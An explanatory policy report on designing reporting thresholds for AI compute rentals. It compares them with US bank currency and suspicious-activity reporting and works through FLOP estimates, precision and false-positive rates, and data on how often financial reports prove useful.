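# Reporting thresholds and false-positive rates for AI compute transactions

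## What is a reporting threshold, and when is a report a false positive?

A reporting threshold is the size above which a firm must tell a government about a transaction. Banks have had to follow such thresholds for decades, and since 2023 governments and researchers have adopted or proposed similar ones for the computing power behind large AI models. If most large purchases are innocent, most reports will concern firms that have done nothing wrong. Whether that is a failure depends on what the reports are for.

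In a hypothetical case, a company rents 4,000 AI chips for 90 days from a firm it has never dealt with. The company says it wants to train a language model for chemistry. Its papers are in order and it pays on time. The firm that owns the chips must decide whether to report the rental to the government.

It would at least notice the order. Egan and Heim (2023) point out in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* that customers who need thousands of chips must request them in advance because chips are scarce, and that deals worth tens of millions of dollars usually go through a sales team. *Beyond Training* (2026) contrasts these large, identifiable customers, who commit to long jobs, with the users of finished models, who send huge numbers of small requests, often through other software. A size threshold suits the company with 4,000 chips much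 better than it suits that stream of requests.

### Counting compute

Compute is the computing power used to train or run AI models. A compute provider is a firm that rents out AI chips, usually through the cloud. A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as a single multiplication, and the total compute of a training run is measured in FLOP. FLOP/s measures how many of these operations hardware can perform each second. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of an A100, an older Nvidia chip with a speed of 312 trillion FLOP/s. Running at that speed for a week, it performs 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP.

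Suppose the company in the invented case rents H100s, a later Nvidia chip. The technical note *peak FLOPS* puts the H100's top speed at about 989 trillion FLOP/s in a number format common in AI training. Ninety days is about 7.78 million seconds, so the whole rental comes to at most

4,000 × (9.89 × 10^14 FLOP/s) × (7.78 × 10^6 s) ≈ 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP.

The invoice lists the same quantity in chip-hours. A chip-hour is one chip used for one hour, so 4,000 chips running 24 hours a day for 90 days use 8.64 million chip-hours. Egan and Heim base their proposal on the fact that a provider already counts chip-hours for billing and knows which chips it supplied, so it can estimate total FLOP without looking at the customer's code or data.

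The estimate is an upper limit, though, because chips in a real training run spend part of their time waiting for data and for one another. If they average 40% of top speed (an assumption for illustration), the total falls to 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. Egan and Heim add that developers use compute on trial runs and revisions, so total use may be two to four times what the training itself takes. That would leave between 3 and 6 × 10^24 FLOP for the chemistry model. The EU's AI Act presumes "systemic risk" in general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, a figure that the rental exceeds but the model may well not. Whoever drafts a threshold therefore has to choose whether to count the compute that a provider sells or the compute that goes into one model.

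### Buying, renting and training

A reporting rule can apply to the sale of chips, their rental, or the training of a model, and the choice determines which firm must report and what that firm can know.

A chip seller knows how many chips it shipped and to whom, but little about what the buyer will do with them two years later. Egan and Heim observe that nobody can recall an exported chip. Rules on sale or ownership usually set thresholds by computing speed, since an idle chip has performed no operations to count. Heim and Koessler note that US Executive Order 14110 of 2023, since revoked, set one threshold in total operations (FLOP) for training runs and another in operations per second for anyone who possessed a large enough cluster of chips.

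A provider that rents out chips knows more, because it sees the hours of use add up, and it can cut off access at any time. US export controls long focused on the chips themselves, and it was unclear how far they covered rentals. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the Commerce Department's export-control bureau had advised that its rules did not cover the service of providing computing capacity. A company barred from buying a chip could therefore rent one by logging in to a data centre in a third country. A rule in force since November 19, 2026 addresses this. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters now need a licence if they know that a data centre will use their chips to provide large amounts of compute to companies headquartered in China, in other countries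 under a US arms embargo, or in Macau. This is a licensing rule with some reporting duties, not a reporting threshold in the sense used here, but it makes the renter's identity matter as well as the chip's location.

The developer that trains the model knows the most, but also has the strongest reasons to give a slanted account. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, warn that governments often depend on self-reporting by AI companies, which may not be reliable. This is a large part of their case for involving providers, who can check a developer's report against their own records.

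The three duties can overlap. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) lists two separate duties, one to notify the government before a frontier training run and one to report large data centres and large foreign cloud jobs. In the invented case, a government with all three kinds of rule might receive three reports about the same 4,000 chips, from the chip seller, the provider and the chemistry company. It might also receive too few reports. A company that trains in its own data centre has no outside provider to report it, which is why Heim and colleagues want internal use to count as provision. If a company rents 2,000 chips from each of two providers, each provider sees only half of the total, because, as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes, usage data stay with each provider.

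### Threshold reports and suspicion reports

American banks file both threshold reports and suspicion reports. Size alone triggers a threshold report, such as the currency transaction report a bank must file when a customer moves more than $10,000 in cash in one business day. The Treasury was considering higher thresholds in September 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* (2026). A suspicion report depends on somebody's judgement. For example, a bank files a suspicious activity report when it knows, suspects or has reason to suspect that something is wrong with a transaction.

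Guidance from FinCEN (2025), the Treasury bureau that receives both kinds of report, distinguishes between them. A transaction at or near $10,000 is not in itself enough to require a suspicion report. The bank needs some reason to think that the customer arranged the sum to avoid the threshold. The duty to file a suspicion report begins at $5,000, but that amount is only a minimum.

A compute rule could take either form or combine them, as Egan and Heim propose. In their scheme, the provider must identify and check customers above a FLOP threshold, but reports only those who match a "high-risk" profile defined by the government. Their suggested warning signs include being on a US export blacklist, having an unclear source of funding, and requesting far more compute than today's leading models need. The provider would check the chemistry company's identity and, if nothing turned up, would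 not report it. Under a pure threshold rule set low enough, the provider would report the company automatically.

### What the reports are for

A threshold report records that a transaction of a certain size took place. It is true if the transaction happened, and it is not an accusation. Calling it a false positive assumes that its purpose was to detect misuse, but a government may want the reports for other reasons.

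One purpose of a reporting threshold is to build a register. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) discusses required reporting of training compute and an international registry of AI chips as ways to give governments visibility into who is developing advanced AI and on what scale. A register should include honest customers as well as dishonest ones. The main errors are therefore missing entries and entries for rentals that were below the threshold but were reported because somebody miscounted the chip-hours.

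Another reason is to help investigators work out, after an accident or a crime, who trained the system responsible. Heim and colleagues want records that tie compute to real legal entities for this purpose. Most such records will never be used, like most security-camera footage, which is a cost but not an error. They also argue that in many cases a provider should keep the records itself and release them only under existing legal powers, such as a warrant, with automatic reporting reserved for cases like a large training run. A government that only wants records for later investigations may therefore not need reports.

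Heim and Koessler describe a third use, for training thresholds in particular, as an "initial filter" that selects models for closer examination. Many of the selected models are expected to prove harmless. Heim and Koessler concede that a low threshold may capture too many models and a high one too few, and they would decide what safeguards a model needs by evaluating it rather than by its compute.

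A report on an honest customer is a false positive only when the purpose of reporting is detection, and the form of the report does not show whether it is. Since early 2025, FinCEN has issued temporary orders that lower the cash-reporting threshold for certain businesses near the Mexican border. The current order, in force from September 3, 2026 to March 1, 2027, requires check cashers, money transmitters and similar businesses in parts of Texas and New Mexico to report cash transactions of $1,000 or more. National Law Review's *FinCEN Reissues Geographic Targeting Order for Money Services Businesses* (2026) describes the order's aim as generating leads and supporting prosecutions linked to drug cartels. The businesses file the same currency report as everyone else, but given that aim, it is fair to ask how many of their reports led to a cartel. Compute reporting could also shift to detection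 if a government collected reports for a register and then began to search them for suspects.

Reports on honest firms still have drawbacks. Sastry and colleagues list the leakage of sensitive commercial information among the risks of governing compute, and Egan and Heim reject a threshold low enough to cover all AI models because it would gather too much information to be useful. Both objections are to the volume of reporting, and they apply whatever the reports are for.

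### What counts as misuse

Misuse here means using purchased compute in a way that breaks a rule or serves a seriously harmful end. There are at least three kinds of misuse, and some are much easier to detect from a transaction report than others.

A prohibited buyer is the easiest to find because only the customer's identity matters, and an official can compare the name on the report with a list. Getting the true name is the hard part. Egan and Heim expect some customers to hide behind shell companies, and would have providers verify the people who ultimately own or control the customer.

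An undeclared training run is harder to identify from a report. Suppose the law requires developers to notify the government of any run above some number of FLOP, and the chemistry company tells its provider that it is training several small models while it trains one large, possibly harmless one. The provider's report looks ordinary. It becomes evidence only when an official checks it against the list of notified runs and finds no match, and even then somebody must establish that the chips were training a single model.

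The worst kind is a model built to cause harm, such as by automating cyberattacks or helping people design biological weapons. A report on the purchase would contain very little evidence of this. Cloud contracts normally stop providers from inspecting a customer's code and data, and Egan and Heim note that some providers sell "confidential" computing designed to make such inspection technically impossible. The invoices for a chemistry model for drug discovery and one for nerve agents could be identical. Some dangerous models would also go unreported. Egan and Heim point to existing specialised models that raise chemical and biological weapons concerns without needing massive amounts of compute.

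A single rental can fall under all three headings, but a blacklisted institute's rental to train a weather model falls only under the first. Any estimate of how common misuse is, or how often reports reveal it, therefore has to specify which kind of misuse it counts.

### Four measures of a test

When a test is meant to detect a specified target, four measures describe how well it performs. This table uses invented figures for 10,000 large rentals, 10 of which involve misuse. The test flags 9 of those 10, along with 100 of the 9,990 honest rentals.

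| Measure | Meaning | In the illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | Share of all transactions in the group that involve misuse | 10 of 10,000, or 0.1% |
| Sensitivity | Share of target cases that the test flags | 9 of 10, or 90% |
| False-positive rate | Share of non-target cases that the test wrongly flags | 100 of 9,990, or 1% |
| Precision | Share of flagged cases that are target cases | 9 of 109, or about 8% |

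The last two rows are easy to confuse. The false-positive rate is the share of honest customers who are flagged, whereas precision is the share of flags that are correct. In the illustration, the false-positive rate is only 1%, but about 92 flags in 100 are wrong because 1% of the honest rentals far outnumbers all the misuse. An official with many reports to investigate will care mostly about precision.

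A low false-positive rate means little without the test's sensitivity, since a test that never flags anything has a false-positive rate of zero. *Fundamentals of Data-Driven Approaches to Acoustic Signal Detection, Filtering, and Transformation* (2025) calls it "unscientific" to discuss either rate alone. Lowering the score at which a detector raises a flag tends to increase both the number of targets it catches and the number of innocent cases it flags.

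What a test looks for also matters. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) tries to detect AI training from the electric current that chips draw. It sets its flagging threshold so that about 5% of the short stretches of recording used for calibration, all from honestly declared work, would exceed it. One customer produces many such stretches, so this does not mean that 5% of honest customers would be flagged. Training is also usually legal, so even if every flagged run were training, the flags would not show whether any run broke a rule.

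A reporting threshold flags every rental above it, whether or not the rental involves misuse. Within that group, the sensitivity and the false-positive rate are therefore both 100%, and the precision equals the base rate of misuse. If one in 1,000 rentals above the threshold involves misuse, one in 1,000 reports will concern misuse, however carefully the provider fills in the form.

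## How do banks decide which transactions to report?

American banks have almost no discretion over whether to report large amounts of cash brought in by a customer, though adding up the cash can be harder than it sounds. For a suspicious activity report, software or an employee first flags something unusual, and bank staff then decide whether it is suspicious enough to report to the government.

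### A cash deposit

Suppose a man deposits $5,000 in cash into his own account and, later the same business day, $6,000 in cash into his employer's account. Neither deposit exceeds the $10,000 threshold for cash reports. But if the bank knows he made both, it must treat them as a single $11,000 deposit and report it, according to FinCEN guidance that uses this example.

The Bank Secrecy Act required reports to be highly useful to law enforcement but named no dollar amount, according to the Government Accountability Office's audit *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024). The Treasury set the $10,000 threshold by regulation in 1972 and has never adjusted it for inflation. In 1987, it added the duty to combine transactions because some customers were splitting their cash to stay below the threshold.

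eCFR's *§ 1010.313 Aggregation*, the online text of the federal regulation, specifies which cash transactions a bank must add together under that duty. The bank must count cash across all its domestic branches, but not cash at other banks. It totals money coming in separately from money going out, so a $6,000 deposit and a $5,000 withdrawal do not make $11,000. Cash that arrives at night, over a weekend or on a holiday counts as received on the next business day. A customer who deposits $6,000 on Saturday and $5,000 on Monday therefore triggers a report, even though the same deposits on Monday and Tuesday would not.

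A bank has to combine transactions only if it knows that they are by or for the same person, and banks differ in how hard they try to find out. Some of the banks that GAO interviewed record who is making every cash transaction, some start at amounts as low as $500, and three large banks collect the information only above $10,000. Those three could easily miss the two deposits in FinCEN's example.

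FFIEC's *Currency Transaction Reporting*, part of the manual that US bank regulators write for their examiners, presumes that separately incorporated businesses are independent, even if one person owns them all. The bank combines their cash transactions only if it finds that the businesses do not operate separately, for instance because they share staff and an address, or one company repeatedly pays another's bills.

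Once the total passes $10,000, the bank must identify the people involved, who in the example are the man who carried the cash and the employer for whom he made the second deposit. The bank checks the man's identity against a document such as a driving licence and records its number. FFIEC notes that the bank may not write "known customer" on the form. The form has 57 fields, some of which can hold hundreds of entries. One large bank told GAO of reports with more than 750 parties, and investigators complained that such reports can combine unrelated transactions and make the money harder to trace.

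*Reports Required To Be Made By Banks*, in the eCFR, lets banks exempt some customers from large-cash reporting, including other banks, government bodies, companies listed on the main stock exchanges and those companies' majority-owned subsidiaries. An ordinary business can also qualify, normally after holding an account for two months, if it frequently makes large cash transactions, which FinCEN interprets as five reportable ones. Businesses that mainly sell cars, run casinos, practise law or lend as pawnbrokers cannot qualify in this way. For listed companies and ordinary businesses, the bank must file a form to claim the exemption and review it every year. Banks must still report suspicious activity by exempt customers, and a sharp rise in an exempt customer's cash transactions may itself warrant a report.

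Banks make little use of exemptions. Representatives of large and regional banks told GAO that exempting a customer takes more time, costs more and carries more legal risk than filing the reports. Many smaller banks said that few of their customers qualified. Officials from three federal investigative agencies, including the Secret Service, told GAO that they would support exempting more low-risk cash businesses, such as well-established restaurants.

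The bank must file the report electronically within 15 calendar days of the transaction and keep a copy for five years. The report goes into FinCEN's database, where nobody has to read it, and investigators never open most reports. They typically search the database for a name they already have. GAO counted 327 law enforcement agencies with direct access, each under a written agreement with FinCEN. Financial regulators and intelligence agencies can also search the database. Agencies without direct access must ask FinCEN or a state coordinator to search for them. FinCEN's search tool logs what users view, but as of March 2023 nine federal agencies could also download the data and combine them with their own. Those agencies must keep access logs, but FinCEN does not track what happens to the copies.

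### A suspicion report

Congress authorised reports of suspicious transactions in 1992, twenty years after the $10,000 rule. GAO found that the Treasury did little to cut back the older reports once it had the new ones, so banks now run both systems.

Suppose an account that normally receives only a monthly salary suddenly receives $60,000, and the bank's monitoring software raises an alert. Such software may apply fixed rules or compare customers with their own past behaviour and with similar customers. FFIEC's *Suspicious Activity Reporting* describes typical filters, such as one for cash transactions between $7,000 and $10,000 and another for repeated $3,000 transactions that reach $30,000 over 15 days. Each bank chooses its own filters and should test them regularly. Alerts can also come from a cashier who notices something strange or from a police inquiry about a customer.

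An analyst then looks at the account and what the bank knows about its owner. If the analyst finds an innocent explanation, such as an inheritance, they can close the alert without a report to the government. Otherwise the analyst writes up the findings, often with a recommendation, and a senior employee or a committee decides whether to file. The bank doesn't have to establish that a crime took place. FFIEC calls the decision "inherently subjective" and tells examiners to judge the bank's process rather than its individual decisions.

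Because of this review, the precision of a bank's alerts differs from the precision of its reports. If the software raises 100 alerts and the analysts close 90, those 90 take up the bank's time but do not become false reports to the government. Banks file threshold reports without this kind of review.

The usual $5,000 minimum has exceptions. FFIEC gives a minimum of $25,000 for some known or suspected crimes if the bank cannot identify a suspect, and no minimum for crimes by bank insiders. A bank may also report smaller sums voluntarily.

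A bank has 30 days to file a report, or 60 if it cannot identify a suspect. This period starts when a review gives the bank reason to suspect something, not when the computer raises the alert. In urgent cases, such as a continuing laundering scheme, the bank must also telephone the authorities at once.

Nobody at the bank may tell the customer about the report. If a private litigant subpoenas it, the bank must refuse and inform FinCEN. The secrecy covers the report's existence but not the facts behind it. Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026) describes a joint statement of September 2, 2026, in which regulators confirmed that a bank may ask customers where their money came from, or tell them that it has restricted an account over suspected fraud.

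Federal law protects a bank from civil liability to the customer for reporting a transaction, but failing to report one can break the law. A cautious bank therefore has a reason to report doubtful cases, since an unnecessary report uses little more than staff time. FFIEC's guidance somewhat weakens this incentive. Under it, examiners should not criticise a bank that followed a sound process and decided not to file, unless the failure to file was significant or in bad faith.

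### Other countries

Australia's Anti-Money Laundering and Counter-Terrorism Financing Act 2006 requires businesses to report to AUSTRAC, the national financial intelligence agency, all instructions to move money into or out of the country, whatever the amount. The threshold for cash is A$10,000. Canada applies a threshold of C$10,000 both to cash that a business receives and to international electronic transfers, and it adds up transactions over 24 hours rather than over a business day. American banks must keep records of transfers of $3,000 or more but have no general duty to send those records to FinCEN.

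In the UK, reporting depends on suspicion, with no minimum amount. Under the Proceeds of Crime Act 2002, staff at banks and other regulated firms commit an offence if they fail to report suspected money laundering. A firm that fears it would break the law by handling the money can first ask for consent from the National Crime Agency, which has seven working days to refuse. The EU's anti-money-laundering directive also requires firms to report suspicions of any amount to a national financial intelligence unit, normally before they carry out the transaction, though member states can also require reports of transactions above a set amount.

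Australia's approach lets analysts search for patterns that no single bank could see, but it puts every small family remittance into a government database. The British approach gives the government far less data on ordinary customers, but no information about transactions that looked normal to the bank.

### The choices for a compute rule

Anyone drafting a threshold for compute has to make the same choices as the Treasury did for cash.

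| Choice | US currency report | Options for compute |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | Dollars in cash | Chips, chip-hours, FLOP or dollars |
| Size | More than $10,000 | A fixed number, or one that an agency updates |
| Time window | One business day | A month, a contract or a whole training run |
| Who files | Banks, casinos, money transmitters and similar firms | Chip sellers, compute providers or developers |
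| Exemptions | Banks, public bodies, listed companies and some regular customers | Perhaps public bodies or long-standing customers |
| Deadline | 15 days after the transaction | Before the work starts, or after the total crosses the line |
| Who may search | Agencies with a FinCEN agreement | One specialist agency, or police and intelligence services too |

The time window is the hardest of these to copy. A cash deposit takes minutes, but the chemistry company in the earlier hypothetical rents its 4,000 H100s for 90 days. At top speed, the chips perform about 3.4 × 10^23 FLOP a day. With an illustrative threshold of 10^25 FLOP, a rule that counted each day separately would never flag the rental. A rule that counted over 30 days would narrowly flag it, at 1.03 × 10^25 FLOP. But if the provider assumes that the chips average 40% of top speed, the 30-day total falls to 4.1 × 10^24 FLOP, which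 is below the threshold, even though the 90-day total is 1.2 × 10^25.

A running total that never resets would solve that problem, but a customer who rents a modest number of chips for years would eventually cross any threshold. The best window is probably about as long as the longest training run the government cares about, so somebody has to keep revising it.

The bank rule on common ownership would also need changing. Suppose the chemistry company and a sister company, with its own staff and office, each rent half the chips. Under the bank rule these are independent businesses, so the provider would count their rentals separately. For compute it matters more whether the two companies are using the chips for the same model, which the provider may not know.

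A report filed 15 days after the event is soon enough for an investigator reconstructing what happened, but less useful to a government that wants to stop a dangerous training run before it finishes. The British consent procedure is a closer model for that purpose, but it makes innocent customers wait for permission, whereas an American currency report delays nobody.

### FinCEN's 2026 proposal

Banks must also run a compliance programme, with internal controls, staff training, independent audits and a responsible officer. In a fact sheet, FinCEN (2026) acknowledges that the existing rules set no standard for whether such a programme is effective. When FinCEN proposed new rules in April 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent complained that the federal government had asked banks to measure success "by the volume of paperwork".

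Under the proposal, banks would put more effort into higher-risk customers and activities and less into low-risk ones. Examiners could not substitute their own judgement for a bank's reasonable assessment of its risks, and bank regulators would have to notify and consult FinCEN over significant action against a bank's programme. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, the test of effectiveness is whether a bank both establishes a suitable programme, which it must keep current, and carries it out "in all material respects".

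The proposal would tolerate some mistakes in how a bank runs its programme. JD Supra's *FinCEN's Proposed AML Regime Changes Focus on Results Not Paper* explains that once a bank has set up a proper programme, regulators would generally reserve significant action for "significant or systemic failures" in running it. FinCEN also accepts that no bank can detect every illicit transaction. A bank that now keeps a filter that raises many false alerts, mainly to satisfy examiners, might feel free to switch it off, and analysts would have fewer innocent customers to clear. But if the bank has misjudged which customers are low-risk, it would take longer to find out with fewer alerts.

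The change would affect threshold reports much less, because a bank has no discretion over whether to report $11,000 in cash. Changing that would require changing the reporting rules themselves. The Treasury's separate review of the thresholds may also consider how long a bank has known a customer, according to PYMNTS.

The proposal replaced one from July 2024, which FinCEN withdrew. Three federal banking regulators joined the new proposal in April. Public comment on FinCEN's version closed on June 9, 2026, and the Federal Reserve published a matching proposal on July 7. Morrison Foerster still described the agencies' rules as proposals on October 26.

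## How many financial reports turn out to be useful?

American businesses filed about 21.5 million currency reports and 4.8 million suspicion reports in fiscal year 2025 (October 2024 to September 2025), according to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). Nobody knows what share of them helped solve a crime. Agencies and banks measure things that are easier to count, such as how many reports an investigator opened, how often investigators asked the bank follow-up questions, and how many suspects had a report on file. The results range from well under 1% to almost 90%, depending on the measure.

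The lowest figures measure the share of reports that led to any result, while the highest measure the share of investigations that involved a report. Both can be right because there are vastly more reports than investigations.

### Currency reports that investigators open

The best evidence on currency reports comes from a December 2024 audit by GAO, Congress's audit agency. GAO obtained records of all 167.5 million currency reports filed in fiscal years 2014–2023, along with a log of each time a law enforcement user opened or downloaded a report through FinCEN's search portal. Over the ten years, users accessed about 9.1 million reports, or 5.4%, and two-thirds of those only once.

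Users had had little time to access reports from 2023, but the share accessed does not rise much with more time. Users accessed 5.7% of reports within three years of filing and 6.6% within five. By the end of the period, they had accessed 7.6% of the reports from 2014.

GAO also found that agencies accessed less than 3% of the same 167.5 million reports during fiscal 2023, either in the portal or in the internal systems of agencies that download the data. This figure covers more computer systems than GAO's other figure, but much less time. It represents between 3.9 and 4.2 million reports. GAO could not narrow the range, mainly because the FBI uses different identification numbers, so GAO could not tell which reports both the FBI and other agencies had accessed.

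Neither figure measures the share of reports that someone eventually accesses on any system. That share is probably higher than 5.4%, because some agencies hardly use the portal. IRS Criminal Investigation recorded 3.6 million accesses on its own system in fiscal 2023 and only 122,000 in the portal. But its own system records an access whenever a page with information from a report loads, even if the investigator never looks at that information.

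### From alert to conviction

The most cited figures on suspicion reports come from banks. The Bank Policy Institute's *Getting to Effectiveness* describes a survey of 19 of the institute's members about their work in 2017. All 19 had assets of about $50 billion or more. The institute lobbies for large banks and wants lighter reporting rules.

| Stage | Number in 2017 | Share of previous stage |
|---|---|---|
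| Alerts reviewed | About 16 million | |
| Suspicion reports filed | Over 640,000 | 4% |
| Reports that led to an inquiry from law enforcement | About 26,000, if the median rate held for every bank | 4% (median) |
| Convictions | No figure | No figure |

About 96% of alerts did not lead to a report, and about 96% of reports did not lead to an inquiry, so there was roughly one inquiry for every 625 alerts. The follow-up rate for currency reports averaged 0.44%, about a ninth of the rate for suspicion reports.

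These numbers are rough. Several alerts can feed into one report, so an alert without its own report was not necessarily a false alarm. Only some of the banks recorded inquiries, and the 4% is the median among those banks, not a share of all their reports combined. Banks also learn of an investigator's interest only if the investigator contacts them, so the figure can miss reports that gave investigators everything they needed.

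The survey also shows that banks find few true matches when they search for something very rare. When the banks screened payments and accounts against US sanctions lists, the median share of true matches was 0.00004%, or four in ten million. Some banks found no true customer matches.

Agencies that receive the reports give higher estimates. Europol, the EU's police agency, found in 2017 that about 10% of suspicion reports in Europe led to further investigation. A study that year for the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, drew on interviews with past and present heads of national financial intelligence units. According to National Law Review, they consistently said that 80% to 90% of reports had no operational value to active investigations. That range is an estimate from experience rather than a count, and a report with no value to a current case could still matter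 to a later one.

The last stage, from inquiry to conviction, is missing because the United States has no complete data on it. GAO's *Anti-Money Laundering* (February 2024) found that each federal agency tracks its own results and that nobody combines them. Its figures from federal prosecutors cover about 8,300 defendants charged under money-laundering laws whose cases ended in fiscal years 2018–2022. About 60% of these defendants had guilty outcomes, and most of the rest had their cases dismissed. The figures do not show how many of the cases began with or used a bank report.

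The FBI's newer numbers come closer to showing how many reports are useful. FinCEN lists about 20,000 suspicion reports and 18,000 currency reports that matched subjects of FBI investigations in fiscal 2025, across five programmes including financial crime, drugs and terrorism. If all were filed that year, they made up about 0.4% of its suspicion reports and 0.09% of its currency reports. Courts also convicted 2,795 subjects of FBI investigations "tied to" such reports that year. A tie could be anything from the tip that started the case to an address an agent looked up afterwards.

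### What the measures miss

An unopened report may concern a criminal whom nobody has investigated yet. Opening a report shows only that an investigator was interested in a name on it, perhaps because the person was a victim, a suspect's business partner or someone with the same surname as a suspect.

The fact that someone accessed a report can be weak evidence that it was useful. In GAO's data, users accessed 5.3% of currency reports that named one to five parties, but 95.3% of those that named more than 500. Investigators complained about these enormous reports, but a report with that many names has many more chances to match a search.

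The log can also overcount or undercount the reports people use. A user can download up to 5,000 reports at once, and all of them count as accessed even if nobody reads them. But the portal's search results already show some details from each report, and a user who needs nothing more leaves no record. However, officials from two agencies that use the reports heavily told GAO that investigators would normally open a relevant report.

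Agencies access older reports less often, but they still use them. In fiscal 2023, they accessed about four times as many reports from 2022 as from 2014. A currency report can go unread for nine years before an investigator learns from it which bank a suspect once used. A search that finds no reports can also be useful: one agency told GAO that a lack of reports from a bank may be a sign of weak controls there.

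None of these figures therefore measures precision, the share of flagged cases that really are target cases. To estimate that, someone would have to investigate every customer in a random sample of reports, including those who didn't look suspicious, and none of these studies did so. An access rate of 5.4% is compatible with a misuse rate of 1% or 10%.

### The banks' case and the investigators' case

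Banks complain that they do a lot of work for little result. FinCEN estimated in 2020 that a currency report takes about eight minutes, and GAO calculated from FinCEN's figures that each one costs about $3.40. Three of the bank and credit union representatives GAO interviewed found the official estimates reasonable, but others put the cost between $10 and $81. If investigators open 5.4% of reports, banks spend about $63 for every report opened on the official estimate, and about $1,500 on the highest one.

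Estimates differ even more for suspicious activity reports. According to Banking Exchange's *FinCEN Underestimates Time Required to File Suspicious Activity Report*, the Bank Policy Institute found that banks spend an average of 21.41 hours on each one, while FinCEN estimates 1.98 hours. At the institute's 4% follow-up rate, banks spend about 535 hours on reports for each inquiry from law enforcement. GAO's *Anti-Money Laundering* (2020) examined 11 banks and found that complying with all their Bank Secrecy Act duties cost about 2% of operating expenses at each of the three smallest, but less than 1% at each of the three largest.

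IRS's *Bank Secrecy Act (BSA) Metrics FY25* (2026) states that the agency's criminal investigators checked 94% of their cases against the database of reports in fiscal 2025. In 88.6% of the investigations they opened, the main subject had at least one report on file, and in 66.8% the subject had a currency report. In fiscal years 2023–2025, an average of 88.6% of the investigations that led to a recommendation to prosecute also involved a subject with a report, and those cases had a 98% conviction rate.

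The conviction rate is weak evidence that the reports are useful, because investigators recommend prosecution only when they think the evidence is strong. Without the same percentage for similar businesses that nobody suspects, the 66.8% cannot show how well a currency report distinguishes the guilty from the innocent. Tax investigators often look at owners of businesses that handle cash, and these owners often have currency reports on file whether or not they cheat on their taxes. GAO counted nearly 11 million business customers in the currency reports of fiscal 2023 alone.

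Far fewer cases begin with a report. Only 11.7% of the agency's investigations in fiscal 2025 originated from any report under the Bank Secrecy Act, although its criminal chief, Guy Ficco, said in an IRS press release (2026) that the data are "often the first signal that something isn't right". Of that 11.7%, suspicion reports started 89.3% and currency reports 9.2%, or about 1% of all investigations.

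*28.7 Million Reports, 275 Investigations* (Anthony, 2026), a critique for the libertarian Cato Institute, misstates these percentages by attributing the full 11.7% to suspicion reports and treating the 9.2% as a share of all investigations. Anthony estimates that the agency opened 2,631 investigations in the year. On that estimate, reports of all kinds started about 308 investigations, of which about 275 began with a suspicion report, the figure in the title, and about 28 with a currency report. GAO had earlier found that currency reports started a similar number, an average of 35 a year, in fiscal 2020–2022.

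The corrected numbers still support the critics' case. Roughly 28 investigations came from 21.5 million currency reports, or one for every 770,000. Suspicion reports produced about one for every 17,000. Other agencies also start cases from these reports, so neither ratio measures the yield of the whole system, but the gap between the two kinds of report is large enough that it would remain even if a good deal of data were missing.

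Anthony argues that if most reports help only after an investigation has begun, the police should get a warrant and ask the bank for its records. GAO's survey of the 327 law enforcement agencies with direct access, 60% of which replied, provides part of the investigators' answer. An estimated 91% considered currency reports important to their investigations or prosecutions. Some officials told GAO that other sources would take longer to obtain, or would not show who had carried the cash. But an estimated 90% of agencies could have used suspicion reports instead, and 64% could have done so about as efficiently.

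Surveys of users are biased because the agencies get the information free and the banks pay for it. FinCEN's own surveys have a worse problem, which is low response rates. In its latest survey, 91% of respondents called the data valuable, but only about 1,400 users responded, and FinCEN warns that low response rates may make the results less useful. In the 2018–2022 surveys that GAO examined, between 2% and 10% of users replied.

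### What happens when the threshold moves

GAO's data show that investigators access reports of large cash transactions only modestly more often than reports of small ones. They accessed 5.0% of reports of transactions between $10,000 and $20,000, and 8.5% of those above $72,880, which is the 1972 threshold of $10,000 adjusted to 2023 dollars. Raising the threshold would therefore remove some reports that investigators access, along with many that they don't.

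The next table estimates the effect of each higher threshold, using GAO's counts of reports by size for fiscal years 2014–2023. It counts only access through the portal and assumes that customers would have moved the same amounts of cash whatever the threshold.

| Threshold | Reports removed | Accessed reports lost | Access rate among the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 (actual) | None | None | 5.4% |
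| $20,000 | 64% | 59% | 6.2% |
| $30,000 | 79% | 74% | 6.9% |
| $50,000 | 89% | 84% | 7.8% |
| $72,880 | 93% | 89% | 8.5% |

A threshold of $72,880 would have spared businesses 93% of the reporting work. It would also have removed 89% of the reports that investigators accessed, and raised the access rate among the rest by only about three percentage points. The size of a cash transaction is a poor guide to whether investigators will access the report. Agencies surveyed by GAO seem to agree. An estimated 72% saw no difference in usefulness between reports above and below $50,000, and 16% preferred the smaller ones.

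GAO calculates that adjusting the threshold for inflation each year would have cut currency reports by at least 90% in every year since 2014. Even small changes to the threshold have large effects, because most reported cash transactions are only just above it. A FinCEN analysis cited by GAO found that doubling the thresholds for both kinds of report would have cut currency reports by 65% in 2018, but suspicion reports by only 21%. Suspicion reports would have fallen less because most evidently involved sums well above the minimum.

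Tax investigators cite small reports in defending the current threshold. In 46.0% of the investigations that the IRS opened in fiscal 2025, the main subject had a currency report below $20,000, and the median cash deposit on the reports in its investigations was $12,000. These figures are weaker evidence for the threshold than they seem, because about 64% of all currency reports fall between $10,000 and $20,000, so a random sample would also be mostly small reports. The 46.0% also includes subjects with larger reports on file, who would still have appeared in the database under a higher threshold.

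The agency has a better argument based on small transactions that add up to a reportable total. Among its fiscal 2025 investigations that involved a currency report, 89.1% had at least one report in which the bank had combined several transactions from the same day. Drug investigators told GAO that dealers try to stay below $10,000 but sometimes trigger a combined report by accident. These customers may interest investigators more than a shop that deposits $60,000 every Monday, and a higher threshold would miss some of them.

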